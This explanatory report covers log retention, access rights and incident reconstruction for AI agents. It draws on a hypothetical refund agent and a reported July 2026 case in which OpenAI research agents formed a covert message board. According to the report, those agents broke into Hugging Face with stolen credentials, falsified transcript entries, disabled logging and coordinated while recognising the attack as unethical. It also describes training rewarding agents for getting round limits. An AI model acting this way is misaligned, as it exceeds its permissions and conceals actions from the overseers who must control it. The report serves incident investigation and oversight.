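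- The court must presume a defect if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. The directive's introduction gives the example of a product without the logging that EU or national law requires.

The second provision could make Article 12 of the AI Act important even though the article sets no retention period. Once the high-risk rules apply, a company that sells a high-risk agent without proper logging may have to prove in court that the agent wasn't defective. People can generally bring claims up to ten years after the product goes on the market, so a manufacturer will want to keep logs well beyond the six-month minimum for its own defence.

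### What keeping the records costs

At 20 kilobytes per event, the refund agent's 20,000 daily tool calls produce 400 megabytes a day, or 73 gigabytes in 183 days and 1.46 terabytes in ten years. At the 20 dollars per terabyte per month assumed for model weights, storing all ten years' output would cost about 29 dollars a month. The agent ran for only 200 days and left 80 gigabytes, which the shop could keep for ten years for about 192 dollars, compared with 180 euros for the disputed refund.

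The estimate depends on how the harness stores the model's input. By the twentieth tool call of a run, the input may contain everything from the previous nineteen. If the harness saves the whole input each time and the average event grows to 200 kilobytes, the ten-year total is 14.6 terabytes, or about 292 dollars a month. Saving only the text added since the last call, along with a hash of the whole input, avoids most of this. Darinor's *How to Build an Agent Audit Trail Before You Need It* (2026) suggests that if space is tight, the harness should hash everything and keep full copies of whatever would be hardest to reconstruct, especially retrieved documents and memory entries. It also recommends recording the version of the log format so that people can still interpret the records later.

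With storage this cheap, it seems odd that many large companies keep so few of their logs. In a survey of 450 senior IT leaders at large companies, half of the organisations discarded or never collected an average of 86% of their logs, according to Help Net Security's *Companies are discarding the logs they need to catch a breach*. The companies spent an average of nearly 2.5 million dollars a year on logging tools, and two thirds said that their log management cost more than it was worth. Dynatrace, which commissioned the survey, sells log monitoring and analysis software, so it benefits if companies conclude that their present tools are inadequate.

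This is partly because companies pay to process, index and search logs as well as to store them, and they have far more systems than one refund desk. Many of the discarded logs are probably repetitive messages that nobody needs, but a cost-cutting team may not know which ones matter. If the refund agent's harness kept a random 14% of its events, the shop would have only a 2% chance of keeping both the day-40 memory record and the day-120 payment record. The shop should exempt payments and memory writes from any cuts, and move older records to cheaper storage that takes longer to search.

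A company can also be wrong about which records it has. Wityak says that organisations asked for logs have reported three days later that they couldn't find them or had never stored them. She expects firewall records of connections to AI services to be among the first to disappear. Once a quarter, the shop could try to retrieve the complete record of one payment from five months earlier and check whether anything is missing.

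The model provider's copies won't make up for a bad retention schedule. Darinor reports that OpenAI's published default is to keep records for 30 days for business customers who rent its models, and that it keeps none for those with a zero-retention agreement. Under the 30-day default, which Anthropic also uses, the provider would delete its copy of the day-120 run months before the complaint. Zero retention protects customers' privacy better, but it leaves the shop with the only copy from the first day.

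### A schedule for the refund agent

Something like this would be reasonable for a shop subject to German time limits. The four years cover the usual three-year limit plus the rest of the year in which the payment was made.

| Record | Clock starts | Keep for | How to limit personal data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment record, with the memory entries read | Payment | Four years, or longer if accounting law requires it | Customer number instead of name |
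| Exact input and tool results from runs that paid | Payment | Four years | Separate key for each customer |
| Tool and message records from other runs | Event | 183 days | Delete completely |
| Record of the run that wrote a memory entry | Last use of the entry or anything merged from it | Four years | Redact the customer's details |
| Nightly snapshot | Last payment made under it | Four years | Keep names out of the memory file |
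| Reasoning trace | Event | One year | Separate storage with fewer readers |
| List of deletions | Deletion | Five years | Record numbers only |

A legal hold suspends erasure for every row it covers. Under this schedule, the shop would still have the payment record, the exact input, the reasoning trace, snapshot 119 and the origin of entry 17 on day 320.

The second row is the hardest to justify to a data protection authority, because the shop keeps customers' own words for four years even though most customers will never complain. If the shop's history shows that nearly all disputes arrive within 14 months, it should delete the inputs then and keep only the payment records for the full period. The tradeoff is that it couldn't replay a decision for the rare customer who complains in the third year.

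## Who can inspect the records

The customer who complains on day 320 has none of the refund shop's records. He can ask for some, and an auditor or a judge can ask for more, but somebody has to decide how much each person should see.

Six of the eleven rows in the day-120 record are enough to answer the customer, and they fit on one page. They are the request, the amount and card, the payment provider's reply, the time, the bank transfer, and the memory entry that explains why nobody asked for a photo.

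An auditor who wants to know whether the shop has a wider problem needs every refund for which the model read entry 17, the revisions of the memory file, the transcript of run 39,518, the replays, and the hashes in the accountant's inbox. Most of this doesn't concern the customer, and run 39,518 is another customer's conversation. The auditor should also get a copy of the page the shop sent the customer, to check that it matches the full record.

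### What each reader can obtain

| Reader | What they need | What they can obtain, and by what right |
|---|---|---|
| Team that runs the agent | Recent transcripts and error messages | Whatever the shop's own access rules allow |
| Internal audit | Payments, approvals, memory history and hashes | Everything the shop holds, if its management has said so |
| The shop, as the model provider's customer | The provider's copy of inputs and outputs, and the exact model version | What the contract promises, while the provider still has it |
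| Affected customer | An explanation and his own data | A copy of his personal data, under the GDPR |
| Outside investigator | Often the whole archive and the model | What the operator agrees to |
| Regulator | Evidence that the operator followed the rules | What the law lets it demand |
| Court | Evidence that bears on the claim | Orders to the parties and often to others who hold records |

Under Article 15 of the GDPR, the shop normally has one month to send the customer a free copy of his personal data. That includes his messages and probably what the model wrote about him. In *Nowak* (2017), the European Court of Justice held that an examiner's comments on an exam script were the candidate's personal data, and a model's guess that a customer is lying seems similar. The shop can remove other people's details, and it doesn't have to hand over the snapshot.

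The GDPR gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic of fully automated decisions, but only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. A dispute over 180 euros may not qualify. Where the right applies, a company can't refuse simply by claiming a trade secret. The Court of Justice of the EU ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that the company must give the disputed information to the authority or court, which then weighs the person's right to the information against the company's interest in secrecy.

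If the customer sues, the records he can get depend largely on the country. In an American federal court, his lawyer could request anything relevant and proportionate to the case, and could subpoena the model provider. A German court can order a party to produce a document that one of the parties has referred to. A customer who has never heard of entry 17 is unlikely to refer to the history of the memory file, so the shop's one-page answer should list the records that exist.

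### What each level of access can confirm

| Access | What the reader can check | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Summary | Whether it agrees with the reader's own evidence, such as a bank statement | Anything that only the shop knows |
| Redacted transcript | The order of the recorded steps, such as whether an approval came before a payment | Whether the missing text mattered |
| Full transcript with reasoning | What the model received and which reasons it wrote down | Whether this run was typical |
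| Search over the whole archive | How many other runs went the same way | What the agent would have done in other circumstances |
| Queries to the preserved model | Whether removing entry 17 changes the decision | How the model acquired the tendency |
| Training data and checkpoints | When the tendency appeared, and what training rewarded at the time | Whether that training caused it, unless somebody repeats the training |

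Readers usually gain most from being able to search the archive, because they no longer depend on the operator to choose the evidence. If the shop gives an auditor five transcripts, the auditor can check those five runs but not a claim that entry 17 affected only five refunds.

On their first two visits, OpenAI's investigators, Wijk and colleagues, worked with about 285 transcripts that the company had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. Because of how they were picked, these transcripts were a poor basis for estimating how many of the agents on the message board took part in the intrusion. On the third visit, OpenAI gave the investigators 1,196 transcripts from a simple search for agents that had used the board.

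People with access to the model can correct a mistaken reading of the transcripts. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes a case in which Gemini 3 Pro was instructed to use only one tool, but used another after the first became corrupted. This looked like deliberate deception, but the behaviour disappeared when the instructions covered what to do if the tool failed.

People don't necessarily get these kinds of access in the order the table lists them. For example, anyone can query a public model without seeing its transcripts, while an internal auditor may have every transcript but be unable to run the model.

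### The terms of the inquiry at OpenAI

OpenAI let Wijk and colleagues in voluntarily, so the two sides had to negotiate what the investigators could examine. They agreed on seven questions:

1. Which models took part, and were they meant for release?
2. What instructions did the agents have?
3. What did the agents do, and in what order?
4. How did they reason, and how did their reasoning change?
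5. Did they take active steps to conceal their actions?
6. Did they work together, and how?
7. Did the ExploitGym test itself contribute to the misbehaviour?

OpenAI asked for the last question. The other six closely resemble questions from METR's own proposal for such investigations.

OpenAI limited the inquiry to the period from 26 June to 13 July. This excluded the message boards that agents had used in training since May and the break-in at OpenAI's own infrastructure after 13 July. The agreement also excluded the effectiveness of the safeguards, the extent of the security damage, OpenAI's internal investigation and its planned repairs. The inquiry therefore couldn't examine why the clean-up of 5 July had failed, or why OpenAI took until 20 July to connect its agents with the break-in.

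The original plan allowed two days on site, from the evening of 29 July to the evening of 31 July. The investigators pointed out limitations in the data in their first two draft reports, and OpenAI invited them back after each one, on 5–6 August and 15–16 August. Over the six days they spoke with nine researchers in some depth. They could request data but couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves or query the locked research model. OpenAI attested that the transcripts were unredacted, and the investigators noticed no sign of redaction.

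METR's policy is not to take payment for such work, but the investigators accepted free use of GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the transcripts. They estimated that this was worth about 400,000 dollars. It is less of a conflict than a fee would be, because the free use covered only the analysis. It's still odd that they had to rely on a model that had taken part in the attack.

OpenAI agreed at the outset that the investigators could describe the general scope and terms of their work, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. The published report opens with a statement that OpenAI redacted nothing important to the conclusions except where the text notes it. The noted redactions include details of how OpenAI trained and used the research model. The investigators' private report to OpenAI had over 100 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed only thirty in the public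 version, so the investigators paraphrased some of the others.

The redaction statement is useful because readers otherwise can't tell how much a company has removed. But it covers only what the investigators saw and wanted to publish. It would not cover a relevant file that OpenAI never gave them or that the agreed scope excluded.

### Whether such an inquiry is independent

Wijk and colleagues believe the exercise sets an excellent precedent for independent investigations. OpenAI brought them in while its own inquiry was still running, shared over a thousand unredacted transcripts, and provided more data when they found gaps. The two extra visits led them to revise and expand their report considerably. The terms also let them publish embarrassing findings, including that some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been communicating.

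Critics blame OpenAI rather than the investigators for imposing very restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. They would prefer something like the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes and can inspect records and issue subpoenas. Airlines and manufacturers help the Board establish the facts, but the Board decides on the probable cause. If companies don't voluntarily offer that much access and editorial freedom, the critics want a law that requires it after serious incidents.

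Some of the best evidence for the critics comes from the investigators. In a footnote, Wijk and colleagues say that METR relies on strong working relationships with AI companies. Although they stand by their conclusions, they knew their report might discourage other developers from inviting outsiders in, and this affected some of their decisions while drafting, editing and negotiating redactions.

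Several AI companies shared non-public information with METR for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR acknowledges that it set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions and that, in some cases, it left out an unflattering claim that it couldn't solidly defend and that had little bearing on its assessment.

METR deserves credit for disclosing this, but readers still can't tell which passages would otherwise have been harsher. A crash investigator, by contrast, doesn't need the airline's goodwill to get access to the next crash. The OpenAI inquiry set a good precedent by letting outsiders read raw transcripts within weeks of an incident, but it also let the company under investigation set the dates and keep its own response out of scope, which later inquiries should not repeat.

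### METR's proposal

METR's general proposal of 28 July goes well beyond what the OpenAI inquiry provided. According to The Decoder, METR wants companies to log all incidents of this kind and investigate the most serious ones in depth. Some selection is necessary because there are so many incidents. METR's *Frontier Risk Report* documented 44 across the industry. Independent researchers would ideally lead the investigations, or at least review them thoroughly.

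Investigators would run the models, search the training data, interview staff, and see either complete transcripts or the environments in which the agents worked. They would also assess whether the developer's planned fixes address the causes. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, but says a narrower one could give the public basic facts sooner.

The OpenAI inquiry fits the description of a narrow first investigation. It included transcripts and conversations with staff, but not the research model, the training data or the planned fixes. Answering the most important questions in METR's proposal, about where the behaviour came from and whether it will recur, would require a second investigation with more access.

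### METR's work at Anthropic

METR has also been investigating this year's other hacking incidents. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* distinguishes that investigation from METR's November report on the pace of research at Anthropic. A 23 November copy of METR's list of updates includes no report on Anthropic's incidents. But the list also omits the published Hugging Face report, so it is only weak evidence that METR hadn't released a report on Anthropic's incidents.

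An outside review depends on what the reviewers can see and what the company later removes. Anthropic could veto or redact any part of METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). It redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. But they had seen only Anthropic's internal risk report, which is the company's own account, and not the underlying records.

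METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on much more sensitive material, including internal data and staff interviews. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. METR says some redactions are hard even to describe without revealing what was removed.

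Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in a post that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies speed up, which would increase the risks that worry METR. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check.

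His argument is plausible for a study of what makes AI research faster. It is weaker for incident records, since a list of the systems an agent broke into is unlikely to help anyone train a better model. Reasoning traces are a harder case, because competitors might learn something from them about how the developer trained the model. A company could let a second outside group see the redacted evidence in confidence and report whether it supports the conclusions.

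### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to do the same. The voluntary White House accord of 29 September includes a promise to work with outside auditors or evaluators. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had started work with access similar to an employee's.

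According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrowly defined redactions. METR may question the redactions publicly as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted content. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* confirms that METR can publish on incidents as well as on general risks. Evaluators to whom Anthropic gives the lowest level of access, such as the biosecurity group SecureBio, have a narrow assignment and need approval to publish.

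OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz describes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). Apollo Research, one of the four, will have six people at OpenAI for four months and plans two reports. It can publish what it learns from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

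| Work | What the outsiders can see | What the company can remove |
|---|---|---|
| Wijk and colleagues at OpenAI | About 1,300 transcripts, the message board, answers from staff | Any non-public information except the general scope and terms |
| Jurkovic and colleagues on Anthropic | One internal risk report | Any part, or the whole review |
| METR on the pace of research at Anthropic | Internal data and staff interviews | Any non-public information |
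| METR's team inside Anthropic, from October (NDTV) | Most internal systems, but not customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | Narrow categories, with no veto |
| Apollo at OpenAI, from November (Mowshowitz) | Selected models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring records | Confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable |

METR's new agreement with OpenAI provides some of what the summer's inquiry lacked. METR can sample checkpoints and read transcripts and monitoring records from the company's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards. It also sets its own priorities within that run. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of Altman's pledge because the assessors don't get employee-level access.

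Evaluators have more reason to be lenient when the company they inspect pays them. METR takes no fee and still admits that it worries about losing access, and a paid firm would lose income as well. Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, though Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic itself thinks pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) also acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

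None of this would help the customer with the disputed refund. If the shop rented its model from Anthropic, Anthropic's evaluators couldn't read his conversation, because they aren't allowed to access customer data.

### What authorities can demand

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models (models that can do many different tasks, like the one the shop rents). Under Article 91, it can demand documents and other information from the model's provider. Article 92 lets it evaluate the model if this information isn't enough to establish whether the provider complied, or if it is investigating a risk that affects the whole EU. It can appoint independent experts and request access to the model through the provider's interface or other technical means, including the source code.

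These powers go further than the OpenAI inquiry, because the Commission can insist on querying a model. But the right to request a transcript is useless if the provider has already deleted it. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used only for research and development before release. The Commission could therefore probably demand access to GPT-5.6 Sol, but perhaps not to the unreleased model that caused most of the damage in July.

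National authorities will be able to request the automatic logs of high-risk systems once the postponed rules apply. The refund agent isn't high-risk, so the most relevant regulator is the data protection authority. This authority can order the shop to provide any personal data and other information the authority needs for its work, including the transcripts.

American state laws rely more on reports than on inspections. California's SB 53 requires large developers to report critical safety incidents and to disclose how much outsiders took part in their risk assessments, but it doesn't require them to hire an auditor. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required yearly outside audits, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. New York City does require yearly bias audits of automated hiring tools. The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of each sex and ethnic group. This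 takes only a table of totals, so a company can pass without keeping any transcripts.

### Who should log the inspectors

Every additional reader could leak the records. The July transcripts contain working methods for breaking into computers, and the refund transcripts contain customers' addresses. METR (2026) sorts what companies tell it into six levels of confidentiality, and only the people directly involved see the most sensitive information. Its team at Anthropic works separately even from METR colleagues who have other projects with the company, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*.

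Inspectors are also a target for attackers. Someone stole METR's key for public models, and METR reports that attackers later probed its public systems systematically, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. It is therefore safer for investigators to read the records on the operator's premises and take away only what they need to support their report. They can publish even less. American law generally bars the National Transportation Safety Board from releasing cockpit voice recordings, but the board can publish a transcript of the parts that bear on the accident. The same rule would be sensible for reasoning traces.

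The archive should record who opened which file, when and why. At the shop, the storage system can write these entries to a log that neither the person opening the file nor the head of customer service can edit, and include the log's hash in the midnight email to the accountant. The log should include the reason for access because customers can ask for it. In *Pankki S* (2023), the European Court of Justice held that people can find out when and for what purpose somebody consulted their data, though usually not which employee did.

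An outside investigation is more difficult. If the company can read the investigators' searches in real time, it learns what they suspect and can prepare its answers. But the company also has a good reason to want an alert if somebody starts copying a million transcripts. One solution is for the company to see only how much data each investigator opens, while a third party that both sides accept keeps the search terms sealed until the report comes out. The investigators should keep their own copy of the search terms so that others can repeat the searches.

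The log should also cover AI agents that read for the investigators and name the person responsible for each. Wijk and colleagues had to leave much of their reading to such agents. If a finding turns out to be wrong, the log would show whether a person had opened the transcript behind it.

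## Reconstructing what happened and who is responsible

An investigator who has all the refund shop's records on day 320 still has to turn them into an account of one payment. The records come from systems with different clocks and different names for the same run, and some of them may be missing. Mistakes are easier to catch if the investigator works in this order:

1. Fix the questions. The shop wants to know what led the agent to pay without a photo, and whether anybody had the authority to waive it.
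2. Gather independent sources. The harness log, the payment provider's log and the bank ledger come from three organisations, so one faulty program can't distort all of them.
3. Align the clocks. If the payment provider's clock runs 90 seconds slow, the payment seems to come before the call that ordered it.
4. Link messages to runs. Each payment and each memory entry needs the number of the run that produced it.
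5. Test completeness. The investigator picks 100 refunds at random from the bank ledger and looks for each one in the harness log.
6. Test integrity. She recomputes the hashes and compares them with those in the accountant's inbox.
7. Infer causes. This comes last because an explanation based on half the runs may not survive the other half.

An investigator who finds a gap in step 5 goes back to step 2. At OpenAI, the outside investigators had to go back twice because of gaps in the data.

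### Messages, transcripts and missing times

Wijk and colleagues agreed on their questions with OpenAI before they started. Their evidence came mainly from the message board and the transcripts.

The agents had written their messages as directory names in the cache of OpenAI's package service. On 20 July OpenAI copied the relevant part of the cache, which held about 20 million files and directories. About 1.2 million entries began with "zz", the prefix the agents used for their messages. Most were fragments of files that agents had cut into hundreds or thousands of pieces. After reassembling them, Wijk and colleagues counted about 6,000 files and 63,000 separate messages. They also went through the other 18.8 million entries with an OpenAI researcher and found nothing that looked like deliberate communication.

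The transcripts, about 1,300 of them, contained the agents' full reasoning. Both the transcripts and the cache came from OpenAI, so they were less independent than an investigator would like, but they recorded the same events in different ways. If an agent posted a message, the transcript should show the agent writing it, and the cache should contain the posted message.

The transcripts had no time stamps on individual actions, and OpenAI said it couldn't reconstruct them with the time and computing power available. The investigators looked for moments when an agent had seen the real time, for example by checking its computer's clock. They then spaced the actions between two such moments evenly in time. If an agent saw 14:00 and later 14:10, with nine actions in between, they timed the third action at 14:03.

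To test the method, they hid known times one at a time and estimated each from its neighbours. In about 139,000 cases, the median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes. The worst was about nine hours off. Known times tend to cluster, so this test is weak evidence of accuracy in stretches where an agent rarely saw a clock, and the investigators expect some estimates there to be wrong by hours. OpenAI also retrieved the true times of 20 actions, and the estimates for these were off by a few minutes at most.

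We can tell whether agents found Hugging Face credentials before they broke in even if the times are a few minutes off, because those events were most of a day apart. But when several agents make similar discoveries within minutes of each other, the same error can hide which agent was first. The refund agent's payment call and its result were two seconds apart. If the harness hadn't recorded times, a method that is typically 12 seconds off couldn't establish the order of calls that close together from different runs.

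### Which agent wrote which message

The agents signed their messages with names they had made up, often from their task numbers. At first the investigators weren't sure that each name belonged to one agent. They also mistook "PHASEONE", which appeared in many messages, for a stage of some joint project. They learned that it was part of an agent's name only on their third visit, when they had far more transcripts. By then they could trace nearly any message to its author, and they found that the names were mostly reliable.

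On 13 July an agent posted under another agent's name by mistake and set off an unwanted action. Some agents responded by signing their messages with cryptographic keys. By the end of that day, at least 19 had published keys, and together they had sent 429 signed messages. A signature shows which key signed a message but not which run held the key, so the investigators still needed the transcripts.

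Linking messages to runs made it possible to trace orders from one agent to the next. The agent that started the board passed its notes to a newcomer with the same task and a much larger budget. The newcomer then handed out hundreds of assignments, and the recipients often passed on parts of them. Of 30 randomly chosen agents, 9 had received work that originated with the newcomer. No person had authorized it to assign work. A log of official delegations, such as the one Kuehlewind and Birkholz propose, would have shown none of these orders unless somebody also logged the message board.

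### How much of the evidence was missing

The investigators tested completeness by taking random messages from the board and looking for the transcript in which an agent had written each one.

| Transcripts searched | Messages sampled | Result |
|---|---|---|
| First set, about 285 | 15 about the attack | Investigators traced 3 |
| Same set, searched later by OpenAI | The same 15 | OpenAI traced 6 |
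| Same set, larger test by OpenAI | About 300 about the attack | OpenAI traced 25% |
| Fuller set, about 1,300 | 100 on any subject | 93 traced to the exact action, 6 more to a likely author |

Fifteen messages is a tiny sample. If investigators can trace 3 of them, the true share of traceable messages could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 48%. Because that whole range is below half, the result still suggested that most of the attack was missing from the first set. With 6 of 15, the range would have been 16% to 68%, which includes values on both sides of half, so OpenAI's larger test was worth doing. OpenAI put the share at roughly 30%, allowing for messages that its search had missed.

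The test also led OpenAI to collect more data for the investigators. On 3 August they had proposed broader datasets, but OpenAI chose to continue with the existing ones because collecting more would take substantial time. After both sides measured the gap, OpenAI collected the fuller set and invited the investigators back.

In the fuller set, the investigators could not find an author for only one message in 100. They concluded that the agents in that set accounted for well over 95% of the board's activity. But many transcripts lacked segments, so the investigators believe they captured only a little over 90% of the activity. For example, an agent or one of its background programs posted three of the sampled messages between 30 minutes and three and a half hours after the agent's transcript ended. Two more came from a period that a container reset had wiped from the record.

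A sample from the board can't show what agents communicated elsewhere. OpenAI estimates that this part of the cache held at least 95% of the agents' unauthorised communication through the package service, but some agents also exchanged files through outside services. The refund shop's test has the same weakness because it starts from the bank ledger. It can find payments missing from the log, but not a customer whom the agent wrongly refused, because a refusal isn't recorded in the ledger.

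### Whether anybody had changed the evidence

About 7% of the transcripts contained entries that agents had falsified, all in small tests. It is less clear whether agents altered the message board. Agents sometimes tried to edit or delete messages there, but the investigators never saw one succeed. However, OpenAI copied the board on 20 July, a day after other agents had gained administrator access to the cluster that ran the package service. Those agents could probably have altered the board, and the investigators had no transcripts from that day. If OpenAI had stored a hash of the board's contents outside the cluster every hour, the investigators could have checked for changes.

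Agents can also prevent evidence from being created. *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (Willison, 2026) reproduces a command that an agent used to join a private network during the attack. The command kept the program's state only in memory and turned off the logs that the program would normally send to its maker.

### Reading with AI analysts

At five million tokens each, the 1,300 transcripts would contain nearly five billion words. A person reading 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need about 160 years to read them. The investigators had six days on site, so they gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which used about $400,000 in free API credits.

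These analysts ran twelve searches over the full set, each for one kind of behaviour. In one, they looked for agents that had tried to warn a human about the cheating or the attack. They found none, only between three and six that had briefly considered it and then done nothing.

The analysts made mistakes that took the investigators some time to notice. One analyst left out a large amount of data when it prepared a chart. Another made up differences between two sets of transcripts. The analysts also tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about. One agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code, with a harmless-looking description, and the analyst's summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive. The analysts produced well over a thousand pages, and the investigators didn't have time to read much of the output from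 several searches.

Wijk and colleagues think that a sensible human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of these errors, but that the inquiry would have been impossible in six days without AI. Both seem right, so the practical answer is to prefer giving AI analysts tasks whose results a person can check quickly. If an AI analyst claims to have found the line where an agent wrote a message, a person can open the transcript and look, whereas checking a claim that the agents cooperated impressively takes days.

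GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack. The investigators didn't notice it lying to them, but they aren't confident they would have. They also worried that reading about agents that colluded might encourage it to collude too. A model from another developer could have read a sample of the transcripts, although both models might miss the same things. Investigators could also add transcripts whose contents they already know. If the model finds 18 of 20 planted events, they can roughly estimate how much it misses, at least for events like those.

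Finding a usable model to analyse the logs is also a problem. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company first sent its logs to commercial models, but the providers' safety filters blocked them because the logs were full of real attack commands. It then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own computers, which also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company. Wijk and colleagues had trouble with safety filters too, until OpenAI switched them off for the inquiry. Hugging Face didn't know at the time which model had attacked it, so it could have unknowingly chosen the same model to analyse the logs.

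### Hugging Face's separate reconstruction

Hugging Face reconstructed the intrusion from its own side, without any of OpenAI's transcripts. While stopping the intrusion, its staff recovered logs from a third-party computer that the agents had taken over and used as a base. They matched the commands in those logs with Hugging Face's own records. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes the result, which covers about 17,600 actions in about 6,280 clusters between 02:28 UTC on 9 July and 14:14 on 13 July. GLM-5.2 helped decipher most of the encrypted programs that the agents had used.

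Most of those actions failed (Fortune, 2026), so investigators had to find the few that mattered. SANS, which trains security specialists, describes the logs as polluted with agents' monologues and with benchmark code that resembled rootkits, programs that hide an intruder. An investigator who assumed all of that code was used against Hugging Face would have overstated the damage. Hugging Face says AI analysis let it separate real effects from decoys in hours instead of the usual days.

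The two inquiries came into contact on 20 July, when OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*).

A long random credential doesn't match by chance, so this was a much better link than similar dates or methods. It wasn't proof, because two intruders can steal the same credential, but the server address and storage account also matched, which made the case convincing. An organisation that suspects its agent of something should therefore look for identifiers like these first, because a general question, like the one OpenAI had asked on 17 July, gives the other side nothing to match.

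HiddenLayer's *Field Artifacts from the July 2026 Agent Intrusion* examines over 500 files that agents had left in public repositories, evidence that neither company's logs had filtered. HiddenLayer sells security for AI systems, so it has a commercial interest in the subject, but it fairly describes both companies' accounts as reconstructions from what the intrusion left in logging systems.

The reconstructions mostly agree on what the agents did but differ on why. Hugging Face inferred that the agents wanted to steal the solutions to their test, and OpenAI describes the motive similarly. Wijk and colleagues, who had read the agents' reasoning, concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Within hours of starting the board, agents had worked out how to calculate the secret codes that counted as correct answers. They held back because they believed the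 scorer would also check how they had obtained the codes.

OpenAI used no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the codes. Nobody could have inferred this motive from Hugging Face's logs, because it rested on a false belief that appeared only in the agents' messages and reasoning. Hugging Face knew that the agents had opened five datasets related to such tests, but that fits either explanation.

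### How well software finds the step that went wrong

An AI that can read transcripts might also be able to find the step that caused a failure. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, a benchmark of failed runs from 127 systems of cooperating agents. For each run, human annotators marked the agent responsible and the decisive step, which is the earliest step that, if corrected, would have made the run succeed. The best method in the paper identified the right agent in 53.5% of cases and the right step in 14.2%.

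Later results have surpassed those figures. *Abduct, Act, Predict* (West, Weng and colleagues, 2025) had the model check whether correcting each suspected step would have prevented the failure. This method found the right step in 47.5% of the benchmark's automatically generated systems and 29.3% of those designed by people. The 2026 tests by Dai and colleagues and by Shah and Kathrotia gave much higher rates, at least 74% for naming the fault in coding runs and over 98% for finding the faulty step in simulated runs.

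These results don't show a single upward trend, because the tasks differ and Shah and Kathrotia planted the faults themselves. Naming a fault is also easier than finding the exact step where it occurred. But in their tests, an ordinary trace of the same runs led to the right step only about a tenth of the time. For an organization that has to choose, better records are probably a safer investment than a better model to read them.

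Even a perfect tool of this kind would struggle with the refund. The decisive step was saving entry 17 in run 39,518, nearly 80,000 runs before the agent paid in run 119,412. A program that reads one transcript at a time would find only that the agent correctly followed its own memory.

### What caused the July incident

The July incident might not have happened if the test had contained no impossible tasks, if the package service had kept the agents apart, or if somebody had stopped the run on 27 June. No single step was decisive, but the investigators can say more about what made the incident likely.

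Impossible tasks seem to have been a major factor in agents' use of the message board. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks in ExploitGym (22%) had never been solved by any model. These made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a task that some model had solved. Agents with more room to reason were also more likely to join the board. The two patterns may partly overlap, because hard tasks tend to use up more reasoning.

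Training had rewarded similar conduct. In one training task, an agent had to reproduce a software library that it wasn't allowed to see. It got into where the library was stored, copied the answer, and was rewarded. In another, an agent had to give a post on a test website a particular time, but the website offered no way to set one. The agent took control of the computer to change the time, and was also rewarded. OpenAI found that such probing became more common over one of the training runs behind the research model. This makes it more plausible that training caused the behaviour, but doesn't prove that it did.

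OpenAI also ran an experiment in which agents in ExploitGym were over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure when they ran with the software and standing instructions that OpenAI's customers use. This is better evidence than a correlation, because OpenAI changed the conditions on purpose. But OpenAI calls the experiments preliminary, and it has an interest in showing that its products are safer than its test setups. Wijk and colleagues didn't check the claim, which was outside their scope.

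Over 90% of the agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack joined in. According to their reasoning, they recognised that it was outside their task and unethical, but thought it would help the others, so a simple misunderstanding of the instructions can't be the main explanation.

### From cause to responsibility

Many people contributed to the July incident without being responsible for it. The people who wrote the test hadn't meant to include impossible tasks. The maker of the package service had shipped software with unknown flaws, and strangers had left working credentials in public. Responsibility should depend on who controlled the agents, who could have known what they were doing, and who could have stopped them. OpenAI meets all three criteria because it trained the models, ran the evaluation and owned the environment.

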